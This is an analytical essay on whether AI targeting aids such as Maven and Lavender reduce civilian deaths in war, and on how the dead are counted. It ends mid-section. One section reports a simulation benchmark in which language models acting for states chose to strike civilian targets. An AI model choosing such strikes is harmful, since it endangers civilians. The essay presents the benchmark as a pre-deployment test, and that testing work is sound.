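# Do AI decision aids reduce harm? Testing the claim when the outcome data are disputed

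## The claim that AI aids spare civilians, and what it assumes

An AI decision aid is software that ranks, flags or recommends options to a person who makes the final decision. Judges use these aids when setting bail, radiologists when reading scans, and armed forces when choosing what to strike. The deployer is the organisation that uses the aid, which in war is usually an armed force.

Some armed forces and software firms say that these aids protect civilians, because people who see more of the evidence make fewer mistakes. Critics answer that the aids mostly let a force strike faster and more often, with less thought about each target. The dispute is about how many civilians come to harm when a force uses the aid, compared with how many would have come to harm without it. Yet hardly anyone on either side offers these figures. Civilian deaths in war are hard to count, the parties dispute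 them, and the force that carried out the strikes often keeps the most detailed records.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The US military's Maven Smart System is the targeting aid with the fullest public description. The Pentagon began the underlying project in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains how the system works.

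Computer-vision programs, which recognise objects in images, first scan live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each potential target. The Maven platform then puts these detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and other feeds. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts moved between unconnected terminals, sometimes with printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

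The software uses the merged picture to produce a list of candidate targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can ask for targets of a given type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. The user picks a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons that the software proposes for it, orders the strike, and watches the effects through the same interface. Analysts are supposed to confirm or reject the labels on the images, and officers are supposed to review each target before the strike order goes out.

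Maven's supporters and critics agree that it is fast. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that military leaders credit the project with greatly cutting the time needed to find and strike targets. All of this measures speed and labour, whereas an outcome record would contain data on what harm followed each decision.

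### The case that the aids protect civilians

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made the claim in a television interview in March 2026, when asked about a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. He speculated that the official investigation would show that "the incorporation of more sophisticated technologies would prevent collateral damage", according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. His figures came from the Second World War, when by his account 6 percent of bombs hit their targets and the bombardment before the Normandy landings killed 50,000 French civilians. They show how much bombing has changed in eighty years, but guided weapons arrived decades before Maven, so the figures don't measure what the software adds for a force that already has such weapons. Sankar also argued that planners can now work through thirty versions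 of a plan where they once managed one. This could plausibly reduce errors, but he gave no count showing that it had.

Palantir makes the same case in its corporate documents. In a 2025 response on human rights, it wrote that it builds commitments from international humanitarian law and civilian protection into its products. In November 2026, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* linked the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington.

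Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software meant to spare civilians, which Palantir's engineers demonstrated in June 2025. When someone proposes a target, the software searches a circle around it for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians gather. It always searches the No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian sites. That list can be out of date, so the user may add other sources, such as mobile phone locations or recent photographs from aid groups. The customer decides how wide the circle is, which other sources to search and how many checks to require. The software can catch a hospital that a tired planner has missed, but it will miss a school that is in none of the chosen sources, and a force in a hurry can set a small circle. The engineers didn't say how many strikes the check had stopped or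 how many civilians it had spared.

Mande and Allen, writing for CSIS, make a more careful claim, that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". They infer this from Maven's design, which lets users assign tasks and validate the AI's labels on screen, but they offer no outcome data.

The most detailed case for a benefit comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) used CNA's analysis of several thousand real incidents to identify how each kind of harm comes about, then proposed software that could address the causes. If operators fixate on a target and miss people who walk into the area, a program could monitor the surroundings and alert them. If a building may have changed since planners estimated the likely damage, a program could compare old and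 new images and flag differences such as extra vehicles outside. If a drone crew loses the car it is following and picks up a different one, software could detect the switch. Software could also recognise a red cross or red crescent that the crew had overlooked. Lewis and Ilachinski re-examined a drone strike in Kabul and concluded that such tools might have helped to avert it.

Lewis and Ilachinski's method deserves more weight than a salesman's analogy because it starts from how people actually died. But their evidence concerns the causes of harm, and the benefit of the software remains a forecast. The outcome data they report come from measures that involved no AI. In Afghanistan, commanders changed the rules for air strikes and checkpoints after CNA analysed incidents for the international force. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year, and harm per operation also fell where anyone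 could measure it. So a force can keep the records a test needs and learn from them. Lewis and Ilachinski doubted that forces had the will to do so, because they saw none choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

Some analysts say that AI aids have already spared civilians in Gaza. Blaise Misztal credits two Israeli systems in *Israeli-deployed AI in Gaza likely helps IDF reduce civilian casualties, expert says*, an article on the website of JINSA, the Washington institute on US and Israeli security where he is an analyst. Gospel identifies buildings, weapons stores and rocket launchers. Lavender, in his account, identifies Hamas members by facial recognition. An analyst and then a military lawyer must approve each target. Misztal argues that machine learning minimizes mistakes by narrowing down the likely targets.

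The article cites an Associated Press analysis of Gaza Health Ministry data, which found that the share of women and children among the dead had fallen sharply during the war. That share can fall because fewer women and children are dying or because more men are. The fighting also changed over those months, as ground troops moved in and people fled. And by Misztal's own account, AI had been a normal part of Israeli operations since 2021, so comparing early with late months compares two periods in which the aids were in use.

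In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the blogger benvanroo thinks that AI may well prevent some future Minab but complains that nobody is measuring its effect on civilians, a position both camps could accept. By his own estimate, the language model in Maven adds 5 to 8 percent to its accuracy. His complaint is fair, and it matters because deployers are already acting on the belief that AI spares civilians. After Minab, Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

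### The case that they do not

Many of the doubts are about time. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told the BBC, in a report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that targets are not civilian. Sankar said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). If the 50 people worked ordinary office hours, the labour per strike fell from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Any careful checking now has to happen outside the planning. The fall in hours does not prove that less care is taken, because other people may still spend longer on approval, and much of the old labour was the drudgery that Cukor described.

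Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, doubts that the person who approves a target would still catch a mistake. Klare reports her fear that approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, has said that the tools fail in subtle ways and that operators still over-trust them. When the BBC put a version of this concern to Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK and Europe, he answered that a human always makes the ultimate decision. He deferred to Palantir's military customers, who set the policy, on whether commanders under pressure might have their officers rubber-stamp the output. That may be a proper division of responsibility, but Palantir is poorly placed to promise fewer errors, since the errors depend on how its customers behave.

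Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* objects that even an attentive officer judges only what is on the screen. The software influences which places rank highest on a list and which facts never appear, so an officer who sees a final recommendation and cannot inspect the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing. The article concedes that none of this shows that AI chose every target in Iran or that the strikes AI supported were unlawful.

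Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm, but that its speed makes it harder to check thoroughly who lives near a target. As an example, she cited a Washington Post investigation which found that Israel used AI to generate new targets in Gaza and keep up the pace of strikes after it had exhausted a list compiled over years. Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for one senior Hamas operative from one to 15. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and that these comply with the law.

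Schwarz, Amaral, Jacobs and Spink offer no more outcome data than Sankar or Misztal do. They describe how harm could rise, just as the other side describes how it could fall. The doubters do have one study of outcomes, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars with The Intercept into early US use of the technology in Somalia. Airwars is a casualty recorder, which means it documents deaths incident by incident from open sources. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose when the AI arrived, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. The timing alone doesn't show that the AI contributed to the rise, because other things may have changed in Somalia in those years.

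### Three claims that people run together

Some of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one. The most modest claim is that the aid recognises objects better than people do. Engineers can test this outside combat by showing the software images whose contents they already know. As examples, Lewis and Ilachinski mention a reported accuracy of 92 percent for Chinese software that identifies US military aircraft on runways, and Australian field experiments with software that detects protective symbols.

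A bigger claim is that a team with the aid makes fewer mistakes that lead to civilian harm. Better recognition does not guarantee this. The software may correctly label a truck as a truck while the crew is wrong about who is driving it. An officer may ignore a good warning or accept a bad suggestion. Lewis and Ilachinski make a parallel point about guided bombs, which do not protect civilians whom someone has mistaken for fighters, because the bomb goes where the crew sends it.

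The claim that matters most to people being bombed is that fewer of them die, and this does not follow from fewer errors either. If the reports about Israel's threshold are right, a team could identify every Hamas commander correctly, make no other mistakes, and still kill many more civilians than before, because its superiors had decided to accept more deaths per target. Deaths can also rise because there are more strikes.

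Advocates tend to move from claims about mistakes to claims about deaths. Misztal starts with a claim of fewer mistakes, and the article then offers the AP's figures on deaths as corroboration. Critics reason in the other direction when they take a high death toll as proof that the software picks the wrong targets.

### Measuring errors that the record may miss

A harmful strike is one that killed or injured at least one civilian, whether or not it was lawful. Lewis and Ilachinski define the rate of harm as the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by the total number of strikes. To judge an aid, we need this rate both for decisions made with it and for a baseline of decisions made without it. The rate ratio is the rate with the aid divided by the baseline rate. A ratio below 1 means less harm per decision with the aid.

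Nobody sees the true rates, because a record captures only part of the ground truth, which is what happened at each site. Detection probability is the share of harmful strikes that a record lists as harmful. If 100 strikes hurt civilians and investigators list 60 of them as harmful, the detection probability is 60 percent.

In a hypothetical example, a force carries out 1,000 strikes without an AI aid and 1,000 with one, and the aid reduces harmful strikes from 100 to 75.

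| | Without the aid | With the aid | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strikes in truth | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| On record, if the record catches 60% in both periods | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| On record, if it catches 60% without the aid and 80% with it | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the record misses 70 harmful strikes, but the ratio is still correct because the same share is missing on both sides of the comparison. In the last row, the record has improved, but the ratio does not show the real benefit because the undercount is unequal. If the undercount is unequal in the opposite direction, an aid that changes nothing can appear to save lives.

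### The argument in six premises

The argument starts from the observation that fewer harmful errors are recorded per decision with the AI aid than without it. An advocate needs six premises to conclude from this that the aid spares civilians. A critic who blames the aid for a higher recorded rate needs most of them too.

1. There is a workable definition of a harmful error. Some civilians die because a planner took a school for a barracks, and others because a commander foresaw their deaths and went ahead. Only the school is an error. A record that mixes the two will credit or blame the software for the commander's choices.

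2. The record catches harmful errors equally well with and without the aid. There are ordinary reasons why it might not. A faster campaign may leave investigators less time for each site, while software that logs every step may make mistakes easier to trace.

3. Somebody knows which decisions the aid influenced. This requires a use record, a log of where the aid came in and how. Public accounts of the Iran campaign do not agree even in outline. Klare writes that AI played a major role in selecting targets, whereas Sankar denies that AI is picking them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites come from lists that the military has compiled over decades.

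4. The baseline is fair. What we want to know is the counterfactual, that is, what would have happened to the same targets and the same people had the force not used the aid. Normandy in 1944 is a poor stand-in for that. A better one would have similar weapons, similar targets and similar rules about acceptable harm.

5. A lower rate means less harm. In the invented example the aid cuts harmful strikes from 100 to 75 per thousand. If it also lets the force carry out 2,000 strikes where it would otherwise have managed 1,000, the total rises to 150. With Maven, the increase that CSIS reports in what is possible in a day is tenfold.

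6. The record does not depend on the party that makes the claim. In practice the deployer often decides which strikes to investigate and what to publish. When the international force in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in 2008, Lewis and Ilachinski write, its original purpose was to counter outside allegations. The same data later helped to reduce the harm, so a record that begins as public relations can still be useful. Outsiders, however, have to ask for it. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, address what lawmakers should ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

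## What counts as a harmful error

People who say that an AI decision aid reduces errors may have any of four events in mind.

One harmful error is misidentification, when a force strikes a person or object that it has mistaken for something else. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that sloppy identification can undo even the most careful legal review of a target. At Minab, the planners seem to have identified the building they meant to strike but been wrong about what it was. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked from outdated intelligence, which did not show the school. The building had stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard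 compound until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. At least 168 people died in the strike. Even software that recognises buildings perfectly might not have prevented this error.

A force can also hit the right target but kill bystanders nobody expected, when planners misjudge how many people are in a house. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. It reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household, and that sometimes the target was not at home, so everyone who died was a bystander.

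In other strikes, the planners foresee that bystanders will die and go ahead. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it sets no numerical limit. Whether or not these deaths are lawful, they result from a decision, and a more accurate program would not have prevented them.

Finally, a force can miss a real threat, such as a rocket launcher under camouflage netting. The miss itself kills nobody, but the launcher may later fire on a town. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

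Reducing missed threats tends to increase misidentifications. In an example Wolf invented, anyone who matches a profile completely is a fighter with 99 percent probability, but only half of all fighters match it completely. If a force requires a complete match, one in 100 of the people it flags is not a fighter, and it misses half of all fighters. If it accepts a 90 percent match, it finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. A vendor that counted only missed fighters could truthfully advertise this change as a reduction in errors.

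### One strike, four counts

Suppose software flags a man as a junior fighter because his phone once belonged to one. Planners expect five other people in his house, which is within their limit, and a commander approves the strike. The bomb kills the man, who was an ambulance driver, and eight others. The fighter who used to own the phone lives two streets away, and the software has rated him harmless.

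| What counts as an error | Errors in this strike |
|---|---|
| A person wrongly identified as a target | 1 |
| A bystander whom nobody expected | 3 |
| A bystander whose death the planners accepted | 5 |
| A fighter whom the software missed | 1 |

The bomb killed nine civilians, but no row of the table gives that number. The definition of harmful error that best fits the claim about AI is harm to civilians that resulted from a mistake, rather than harm that was foreseen and accepted. All nine deaths count under this definition, because no one would have dropped the bomb without the mistake about the phone. If the man had been a fighter, the same bombing would have caused three civilian deaths by mistake and five that were foreseen and accepted.

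The line between the three and the five depends on how much civilian harm the planners were willing to accept, and armed forces change that limit. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks in Gaza the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and another said 15. For strikes on a few senior commanders, the army authorised more than 100. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites a New York Times finding that Israel raised its limit per strike from 10 to 20. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American campaign against ISIS, said that the limit there for a low-level commander was typically zero. He needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15. The Israeli army denies applying blanket limits and says it assesses each target individually and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive.

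Raising the limit on civilian deaths per strike can lower the error count while more people die. Suppose a force records an error whenever a strike kills more civilians than the limit allows. With a limit of five, commanders turn down strikes on crowded houses. Of 100 strikes, 80 kill two civilians each and 20 go wrong and kill eight each, which makes 20 errors and 320 deaths. The force then raises the limit to 20, and commanders start approving strikes on crowded houses. Now 95 strikes kill ten civilians each and five kill 25 each. Errors have dropped from 20 to five and deaths have risen to 1,075, though the software could be identical in both periods.

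Something like the first half of this seems to have happened in Gaza. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., recalled that the limit dropped from 15 to five after a week. Attacks then became very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was in it, and the limit went up again.

### Who is a civilian

All of these counts assume that somebody can tell who was a civilian. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and their uniforms are only evidence of that membership. Wolf calls such evidence a proxy feature. Uniforms are reliable enough evidence in a conventional war between states, but fighters in Gaza do not wear uniforms that distinguish them from civilians, so software has to combine many weaker signs.

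A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, lists some of these signs: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. People fleeing bombardment do some of these things too. Wolf's illustration uses ten such signs. Someone who shows all ten has a 90 percent probability of being a fighter, someone who shows nine has perhaps 75 or 80 percent, and someone who shows eight has 70 percent. A commander then has to choose the minimum probability for labeling someone a fighter, and that choice determines how many civilians the software will label as fighters.

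The software's training examples can also be disputed. One source who worked with the team that trained Israel's Lavender system told +972 Magazine that the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He was also bothered that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. B. said that the army sometimes defined an operative more broadly, and the system then began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. Israel also regards Hamas mayors and government ministers as legitimate targets, which +972 Magazine calls a violation of international law. So two investigators who agree on every fact about a dead policeman can still disagree about whether to record his death as a successful strike or a harmful error.

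Presumptions about men make this worse. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the only human check on a junior target was that the person was male, since the armed wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on it, often by listening to the person's voice. The check catches a wife using her husband's phone but not a brother or son using it, and B. said that phones passed on in this way caused most of Lavender's mistakes. If the people who compile the outcome record also presume that adult men near a target are fighters, the record will omit these mistakes too. Counting only women and children, as analysts often do when they lack better data, leaves out the same men.

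Soldiers sometimes decide a person's status after the death. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists. An officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed. An unarmed man can still belong to an armed group, so neither the testimony nor the battalion's record proves how many were civilians. In another case, an army spokesman said one division had killed 200 "terrorists", but the newspaper Haaretz found that only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives.

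### The database of named fighters

+972, Local Call and the Guardian, which reported these cases in August 2025, tried to avoid the problem by using the army's own intelligence. Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate keeps a database of 47,653 Palestinians whom it considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence sources described it as the only authoritative tally of dead fighters, because staff link a specific piece of intelligence to each person they are sure the army has killed. In May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably.

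The journalists divided these figures by the Gaza Health Ministry's total of 53,000 deaths at the time and treated the remainder as civilians:

- 8,900 ÷ 53,000 is about 17 percent, which leaves 83 percent civilians.
- 7,330 ÷ 53,000 is about 14 percent, which leaves 86 percent.

"Civilian" in this sum means anyone the army had not matched to a name on its list. That is too broad, as the sources explained. The database omits fighters whose bodies nobody identified and Gazans who fought without belonging to either group. It also omits political figures Israel considers targets, though most readers would count them as civilians. But the total of 53,000 was probably too low, and if most of the uncounted dead were civilians, the true civilian share could be higher.

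Any fighters missing from the count of 8,900 would lower the civilian share. The army's public estimates of dead fighters were much larger, and its outgoing chief of staff gave a figure of 20,000 in January 2025. With that number, the civilian share is still about 62 percent, well above the 50 percent implied by the one-to-one ratio that Prime Minister Netanyahu had claimed in 2024. There are also reasons to distrust the larger estimates. A security source said that early counts relied on commanders reporting "I killed five terrorists", and intelligence sources traced some of the later claims to a regional command's estimate of 17,000, which came without a list of names. The 83 percent figure is therefore rough, but only a very large number of unnamed fighters would bring it down to half.

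The army did not dispute the findings when it replied to +972 and Local Call, and described its counting as a complex process that draws on many sources. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems. It didn't say which figures were wrong or supply others. The journalists had obtained the totals without the names or the intelligence behind them, so outsiders cannot check individual entries.

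A later calculation put the civilian share of deaths even higher, at about 94 percent. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from ACLED, an independent organisation that tracks political violence, for the months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025.

These percentages are of limited use in the argument about AI because they cover deaths from every cause, including artillery and rifle fire, whether or not anyone used a decision aid. They also combine deaths caused by mistakes with deaths the attacker accepted.

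### How accurately Maven recognises objects

A wrong label from the software causes harm only if somebody accepts it and orders a strike. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't measure harm, although people often use it because the outcome data are so contested and accuracy is easier to measure.

The best-known figures for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the analysts worked with the army's 18th Airborne Corps and that the training images came mostly from deserts. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise by the corps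 in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

A rate of 60 percent can describe two different tools. If the images contain 100 tanks and the software flags 60 of them and nothing else, it has missed 40 threats and endangered no civilians. If it flags 100 vehicles as tanks and 60 are tanks, it has proposed 40 wrong targets, some of which may be civilian vehicles such as buses. Assessing the risk to civilians therefore requires knowing the share of flagged vehicles that are tanks, separately from the share of tanks the software finds.

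The comparison also sets the machine against the analyst, although a decision aid is meant to work with one. A program that is worse than a person on average may still detect what the person misses. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, describes a raid during the early deployment in Somalia in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. At that stage, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Separate scores for the analyst and the program cannot show whether the two together do better than the analyst alone, because that depends on whether the analyst can tell the good alerts from the bad ones.

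Early accounts of Project Maven's performance also fit together poorly. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Manson gave a much less favorable account of the first users' experience to the podcast host Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). She said the software judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything. The analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it. Both accounts could be true if the people who set the test and the analysts cared about different things.

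The software's own confidence is also an unreliable guide to its accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force targeting program that was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

Maven has almost certainly improved since the Bloomberg figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, writes of improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" in an undated page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS reports that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the army exercises of 2023 and 2024. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (August 2026) calls computer vision for spotting changes and tracking objects a mature technology that the US government has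 been slow to adopt. The 60 percent is therefore best read as a historical figure, and critics have weak grounds for applying it to the war in Iran. But none of these sources gives a new percentage, and supporters who say that Maven now matches people have published no test that would let others check the claim.

### Lavender's ten percent

The error rate of about 10 percent that journalists attribute to Lavender is closer to the question, because it concerns people whom the army meant to kill. It comes from a check that sources described to +972 Magazine. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt whole lists without looking at the raw intelligence.

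A random sample of that size is respectable quality control. With 300 people, chance alone would put the true figure between about 87 and 93 percent. The weakness is that the staff checked the machine's classifications against their own reading of intelligence, and had no independent way to establish what each person did. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also a wider category than "member of the armed wing", so a civil defence worker would have counted as a correct identification if the staff accepted him as affiliated. +972 Magazine treats the two categories as the same when it says that 10 percent of the targets were not in the armed wing at all.

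The error rate could also have differed from 10 percent at other thresholds. Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and officers chose the score at which a person became a target. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. An estimate of 3,700 mistakes, 10 percent of that total, assumes that the error rate found at one threshold applies at all of them.

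No matching figure exists for analysts who chose such targets by hand, so the 10 percent could be better or worse than the old method. B. trusted the statistics more than the judgment of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why an AI system must flag more civilians than people do. He treats the reports about Lavender as an illustration because their factual basis is debated. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to decide who is a militant and denied that such a kill list exists. It said the software only assists analysts, who must examine each target independently.

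But suppose the 10 percent is exactly right. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. described a typical calculation as one Hamas member plus ten civilians in the house. A hundred such strikes would kill 1,000 people in the targets' households, along with ten wrongly chosen men. If a perfect program replaced those ten men with real fighters, the error rate would fall to zero and civilian deaths would fall from 1,010 to 1,000. If the army cancelled the ten strikes instead, the error rate would also fall to zero, but civilian deaths would fall to 900.

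### Scoring language models on simulated targets

Language models now also help with military planning, and researchers can test what they would choose to strike without waiting for a war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, in which models acted for the countries involved and chose actions over many turns. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

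Drinkall recorded how often a model targeted civilian objects and how often it targeted dual-use ones, which serve both civilian and military purposes. He also tracked how many civilian deaths the model's strikes caused in simulation. This last measure draws on the limits that armed forces set on how many such deaths they will accept, so the benchmark covers a kind of harm that the tests of Maven and Lavender leave out.

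All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Simulated civilian deaths averaged 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the models look less harmful.

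The design avoids every dispute about civilian status, because the author decides in advance what each target is and what a strike on it would do. It also leaves out misidentification through a borrowed phone or an old map, which seems to be how many of the real mistakes happened. No officer reviews the orders, and the study compares models only with one another, so it cannot show whether human planners would be more restrained. Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. He proposes the benchmark as a test before deployment, and a buyer choosing between two models could reasonably use it to reject the one that keeps ordering strikes on civilian targets.

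## How the dead are counted, and how many are missed

Drinkall could count every death in the simulated crises because the rules of the simulation determined who died. In a real war, people have to find out by recording incidents one by one, collecting names from hospitals, interviewing a sample of households, or comparing overlapping lists. All four methods miss some of the dead and can add people who should not be counted. Researchers who used different methods on the war in Iraq produced estimates that differed by more than half a million deaths.

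### Recording incidents one by one

Airwars begins with claims. Its researchers read local-language news and social media every day, looking for reports that a weapon has hurt civilians. They treat each moment and place of reported harm as one incident, save the posts and videos, look for victims' names, and locate the site as precisely as the images allow. If sources disagree about the number of dead, Airwars publishes a range. Airwars' *Methodology* defines a grade for each incident:

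- Confirmed: an armed force has accepted responsibility for the harm.
- Fair: two or more credible sources report the harm, and the force definitely or probably acted nearby on that date.
- Weak: only one source reports it.
- Contested: sources disagree about who was responsible.
- Discounted: the dead turn out to have been fighters, somebody else was probably responsible, or no civilian was hurt.

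An incident moves from fair to confirmed when the armed force admits it, however good or bad the other evidence is. A force that admits little will therefore have few confirmed incidents. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 99 alleged incidents since 2007:

| Grade | Incidents | Civilian deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | 37 | 91–167 |
| Weak | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | 23 | 53–122 |
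| Discounted | 14 | 11–20 |

US forces, which assess reports by their own procedure, have admitted five deaths. Adding the fair reports raises the count to at least 91, and including all reports except the discounted ones gives between 233 and 387.

Recorders miss deaths that nobody reports in public, such as those in a village whose phone network is down. In Gaza, Airwars also leaves out people under the rubble until a source reports that they have died. It can count fighters as civilians by mistake, because it assumes that a victim is a civilian unless a source suggests otherwise. If sources disagree about whether someone was a civilian, the low end of its range leaves that person out.

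The grades do not mean quite the same thing in every war. Local sources in Gaza rarely name the Israeli army, because their readers assume it is responsible for the bombing. Airwars therefore grades a credible incident there as "fair" if a single source names the force responsible, according to its *Methodology note* (2023). The adjustment is sensible, but it makes comparisons between the number of "fair" incidents in Gaza and the number in Somalia unreliable.

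### Lists from hospitals and ministries

Hospitals keep lists of the dead for their own purposes, and some are very detailed. *The mortality in Gaza in July—September 2014* describes the form that a doctor in Gaza filled in by hand for each death. The doctor recorded the person's name, address and age, the place and date of death, and the causes. If someone under 60 was dead on arrival, a forensic physician examined the body and spoke to the family. In the current war, Gaza's Health Ministry records the bodies that reach hospital morgues and adds deaths that relatives report, according to Spagat (2025), an economist who studies how to measure war deaths.

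Such a list is valuable largely because other people can check it. The ministry publishes almost every victim's name, sex, age and identity number, so an invented person or a duplicate is fairly easy to find.

A health ministry's list of the dead misses people whom neighbours buried without going to a hospital, people still under collapsed buildings, and people with no surviving relative to report them. It becomes less complete as hospitals close, which tends to happen where the bombing is worst. The list can also include deaths that the enemy did not cause, if a doctor or relative blames an air strike for a death from illness or from a rocket that fell short. It also includes fighters, whom the Gaza ministry does not separate from civilians, as OPB's *Over 1,000 people killed during Gaza ceasefire, Palestinian authorities say* (2026) notes.

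### Household surveys

In a household survey, interviewers choose places at random, then homes within each place, and ask who lived in the household before the war and what has happened to them. Researchers then scale the answers up to the whole population. This method includes deaths that hospital staff and journalists didn't hear about.

In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 2,000 households, which reported 393 violent deaths. From these they estimated 75,200 deaths in the whole of Gaza. Each reported death therefore stood for about 190, so each death that a respondent wrongly adds or leaves out changes the estimate by about that many.

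Surveys miss households in which nobody survived, and interviewers usually cannot enter the areas where fighting is heaviest. Surveys also overcount deaths when respondents include relatives who lived elsewhere, because those relatives' own households could report them too. The polling company Opinion Research Business asked Iraqis about deaths in their family in one survey and in their household in the next. In the southern provinces, the share who reported a violent death fell by a factor of five, according to *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024).

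### Estimates from overlapping lists

Two incomplete lists can show roughly how many people are on neither of them. Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a collection of obituaries has 500, and 300 people are on both. The hospital list contains 300 of the 500 people in the obituaries, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of everyone who died, then its 600 names are 60 percent of the total, and the total is 1,000:

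600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

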